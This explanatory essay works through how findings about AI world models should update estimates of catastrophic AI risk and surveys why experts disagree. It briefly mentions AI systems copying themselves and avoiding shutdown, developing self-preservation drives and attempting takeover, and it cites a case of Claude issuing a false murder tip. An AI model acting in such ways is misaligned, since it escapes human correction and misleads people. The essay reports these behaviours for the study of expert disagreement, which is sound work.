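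Reader A imagines 100 equally likely futures. Capable AI arrives in 50 of them, and its goals conflict with ours in 15 of those 50, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A expects the researchers to find the representation in 40 of the 50 futures with capable AI, but in only 10 of the other 50. If they find it, only those 40 + 10 = 50 futures remain possible, and capable AI arrives in 40 of them, so A's probability of capable AI rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A sees no connection between the finding and the system's goals, so the chance of conflict stays at 0.3 and the risk rises to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

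Reader B already puts the chance of capable AI at 0.90, and the finding raises it only to 0.92. But B thinks that developers who can read a system's internals are more likely to notice and correct bad goals, so B lowers the chance of conflict from 0.3 to 0.2. B's estimate of the risk falls from 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 to 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184.

Both readers are reasoning coherently. Someone who is already nearly sure that capable AI is coming has little left to learn from evidence of capability. Becoming certain of it would multiply B's estimate of the risk by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the estimate still falls overall if the chance of conflict drops by more than 10%.

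A and B each hold a coherent position, but either could be wrong. A has to explain why this representation is a sign of general capability, since a probe could also read the cab's location inside the taxi network that failed after a forced turn. B has to explain how a probe for facts would help developers correct bad goals. Experiments that expose hidden goals would be better evidence for B.

### What a negative result must do

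A's numbers also determine what A's risk estimate should be if researchers don't find the representation. They find it in 12 of the 15 futures in which capable AI has conflicting goals. The other three are among the 50 futures in which they don't find it, so a negative result has to lower A's estimate to 3/50 = 0.06.

In general, a person's present estimate must equal the average of what they would think after each possible result, weighted by how likely they consider each result:

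0.15 = 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.06.

If B also gives the finding even odds, a negative result must raise B's risk to 0.356.

| | Now | Positive result | Negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's risk | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| B's risk | 0.27 | 0.184 | 0.356 |
| Gap between them | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.296 |

The finding moves the two readers' views on catastrophic AI risk in opposite directions, but brings them closer together. A negative result would move them much further apart.

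The constraint also limits how alarming an expected finding can be. If A had given the finding a probability of 80%, A's risk estimate could have risen to at most 0.1875. It could not have risen to 0.24, because 0.8 × 0.24 is 0.192, which is more than the present 0.15. So anyone who says a result was obvious all along can't also raise their risk estimate much because of it.

Nobody can consistently hold that finding a world model and finding none would both raise their estimate of the same risk. Their current estimate should be the average of the estimates they would hold after each result, weighted by how likely each result is, so it can't be lower than both. Someone who expects to be more worried after either result should be more worried now.

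This reasoning assumes that people can express their uncertainty as a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* questions that assumption, because most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, not chance. If a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Similarly, somebody who can't decide between A's reasoning and B's could give a range of 0.15 to 0.27. A positive result would narrow it to between 0.184 and 0.24, while a negative one would widen it to between 0.06 and 0.356. The upper end of a range can sometimes rise whether the result is positive or negative, because it may come from a different line of reasoning each time, but each line of reasoning still has to obey the constraint.

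### Switching harms or meanings

People often seem to break this rule when they are really talking about two different harms. Suppose somebody gives even odds to the discovery of a coherent world model in an important AI system, and holds these views:

| Harm | Now | Coherent model | No coherent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate takeover | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Catastrophic accident | 10% | 6% | 14% |
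| Either (assuming they never coincide) | 12% | 9% | 15% |

This person can truthfully say both that a world model would raise the risk of takeover and that the lack of one would raise the risk of accidents. The lack of one would also raise the combined risk of the two harms. A newspaper that quoted both statements without naming the harms would make a sensible position look absurd.

Switching between senses of "world model" has a similar effect. The taxi network trained on shortest routes represented the cab's position but failed most tests of coherence. These results answer separate questions, so the constraint does not require one to be evidence against risk if the other is evidence for it. Someone could consistently find both worrying, perhaps because they fear systems that represent enough of the world to act but not enough to act reliably.

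The constraint also means that the presence and absence of a world model can't both lower the same risk. LeCun calls language models harmless because they lack a proper world model, yet he calls his own design, which has one, safe. Those claims are compatible only because his design also adds guardrails.

A simple way to check whether an experiment can change people's opinions is to ask them beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result. If someone gives the same answer for every result, whether "this shows how dangerous AI is" or "this shows that the fears are nonsense", the experiment isn't affecting their opinion.

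### When the same evidence drives people apart

Readers A and B disagree about what the finding means for goals. Jern and colleagues consider a harder case, in which two people agree on how likely each result would be in every situation and differ only in their prior beliefs. They ask whether the same evidence can make both people more confident in their opposing views. Psychologists call this effect belief polarisation and have often treated it as proof of irrationality.

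If the likelihood of a result depended only on which view was correct, two rational people would have to update in the same direction after seeing it. But if something else also affects the result, and they hold different beliefs about that other factor, they can rationally update in opposite directions.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Suppose each side believes that most experts disagree with it. Suppose also that studies are usually right when the expert consensus is right, but are equally likely to go either way when it is wrong, because researchers are biased towards what they expect. Contradictory studies are then a sign that the consensus is mistaken, which each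 side takes as support for its own view. With the probabilities in the paper, a supporter who was 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime becomes about 88% sure, and an opponent who gave it 20% drops to about 12%.

Findings about world models are also mixed, so they could have the same effect. A decade of contradictory papers might seem to confirm one reader's view that the field plays down danger and another's view that it exaggerates what AI can do. But at most one of them can be right about what the field believes, and a survey could show which.

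In a 1991 study that is closer to the case of an AI incident, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and looked at whether safeguards worked, while opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. People could divide the same way over Claude's false murder tip, which a spam filter stopped.

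These explanations show only that polarisation could have been rational in the older studies. To see whether rational polarisation is rare, Jern and colleagues simulated 20,000 cases for each of several set-ups, with randomly chosen probabilities. Beliefs moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of cases.

They also tested 417 people online. Participants saw how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result that went against their first judgement pointed to a very rare disease, so they had good reason to dismiss it and become more certain. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain (40%). On the whole,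 people adjusted in the right direction, but many did not reason as the theory recommends.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has a deeper objection to using such models to excuse real polarisation. In *Rational Polarization*, he points out that standard probability theory rules out *predictable* polarisation, whatever people's background beliefs. A doctor can't know before she sees a test result which way it will move her opinion. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he argues that people's opinions often change in ways they could have foreseen, which breaks the averaging constraint. Someone who joins a company where everyone laughs at talk of extinction can probably guess what they will think in five years. On the standard theory, they should adjust their opinion now or distrust the later change. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational too, so he concludes that we need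 a different theory of rationality.

### What divides experts in practice

Estimates of catastrophic risk vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median audience member chose the 40% to 60% range, but people worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 272 experts mostly agreed on a "substantial" level of expected harm but differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

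*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

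At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause extinction or an essentially permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

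Different expectations about AI capability also explain little of the gap between the two groups' estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Assuming that only such AI could cause the catastrophe, becoming certain that it was coming would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%. This calculation is rough, because medians don't multiply exactly, but it shows that a world-model finding could hardly narrow the gap if it only changed how likely people thought this level of capability was.

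The groups differed more over whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and when AI would far surpass people at everything. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the other group's was 2045. One of the best cruxes was whether testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

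Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants pictured different events when they answered such questions. Asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a result that met the definition only on a technicality. "The network has a world model" is just as open to different interpretations. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "divergent cruxes", questions whose answers would on average widen a disagreement. The imaginary test of the language model would be a divergent crux for readers A and B, because the expected gap between them would grow from 0.12 to 0.176.

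This was a small group, chosen because its members disagreed, and AI has changed a lot since 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader sample of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Their answers to nine statements fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can simply turn off. Those in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

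None of the nine statements mentioned understanding or world models. The closest was that existing methods can produce AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and 27% agreed. The five beliefs most closely linked to one another concerned goals, shutdown, self-preservation and how seriously to take catastrophe, and did not include this one. One respondent wrote that language models have a broad understanding but no objectives, treating understanding and danger as separate matters.

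Field also found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to consider the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Giving participants a short text about AI risk hardly changed their views.

An older survey did cover both understanding and catastrophe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 language technology researchers a few months before ChatGPT came out. They found that 51% thought a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI would cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

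Researchers who believed that language models can understand language were more likely to think that recent work was moving towards human-level AI, with a correlation of 0.42. The link between belief in understanding and belief that AI could cause a catastrophe was not among the 20 strongest between different topics, so its correlation was at most 0.28, which would account for no more than about 8% of the variation. A statistical analysis of which opinions tend to go together grouped belief in understanding with enthusiasm for larger models, and belief in catastrophe with pessimism about the field, including the view that most of its research was scientifically dubious.

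The link between believing that AI understands and fearing catastrophe may be weak because it combines two stronger, opposing links. The question about catastrophe covered stupid decisions by AI as well as clever ones. If this belief makes people fear a takeover more and accidents less, the two effects would partly cancel out. A survey that asked about takeovers and accidents separately could test this.

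The explanation of the death-penalty study depends on people misjudging the consensus, and the same survey shows that researchers can be badly wrong about it. On average, they predicted that 47% of their colleagues would say that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. On the question about understanding, their average prediction of 49% was almost exactly right.

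*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides more recent evidence from public arguments. The study used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and traced each disagreement to its roots. About 40% of the roots concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. The share concerning present facts was half what one would expect from how often the guests cited facts.

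That leaves about 4% for definitions, which is evidence against blaming the whole dispute on confused words. The method may miss some of the confusion, though, because it detects incompatible claims about the same proposition. Two guests who used "world model" in different senses would not be making incompatible claims, even if they argued.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate about existential risk as a disagreement over whether AI is a designed artefact that its makers can anticipate and control, or an emergent process that goes beyond what they can foresee. Both sides can cite Othello-GPT, because nobody designed its internal representation of the board, yet researchers learned to read and change it.
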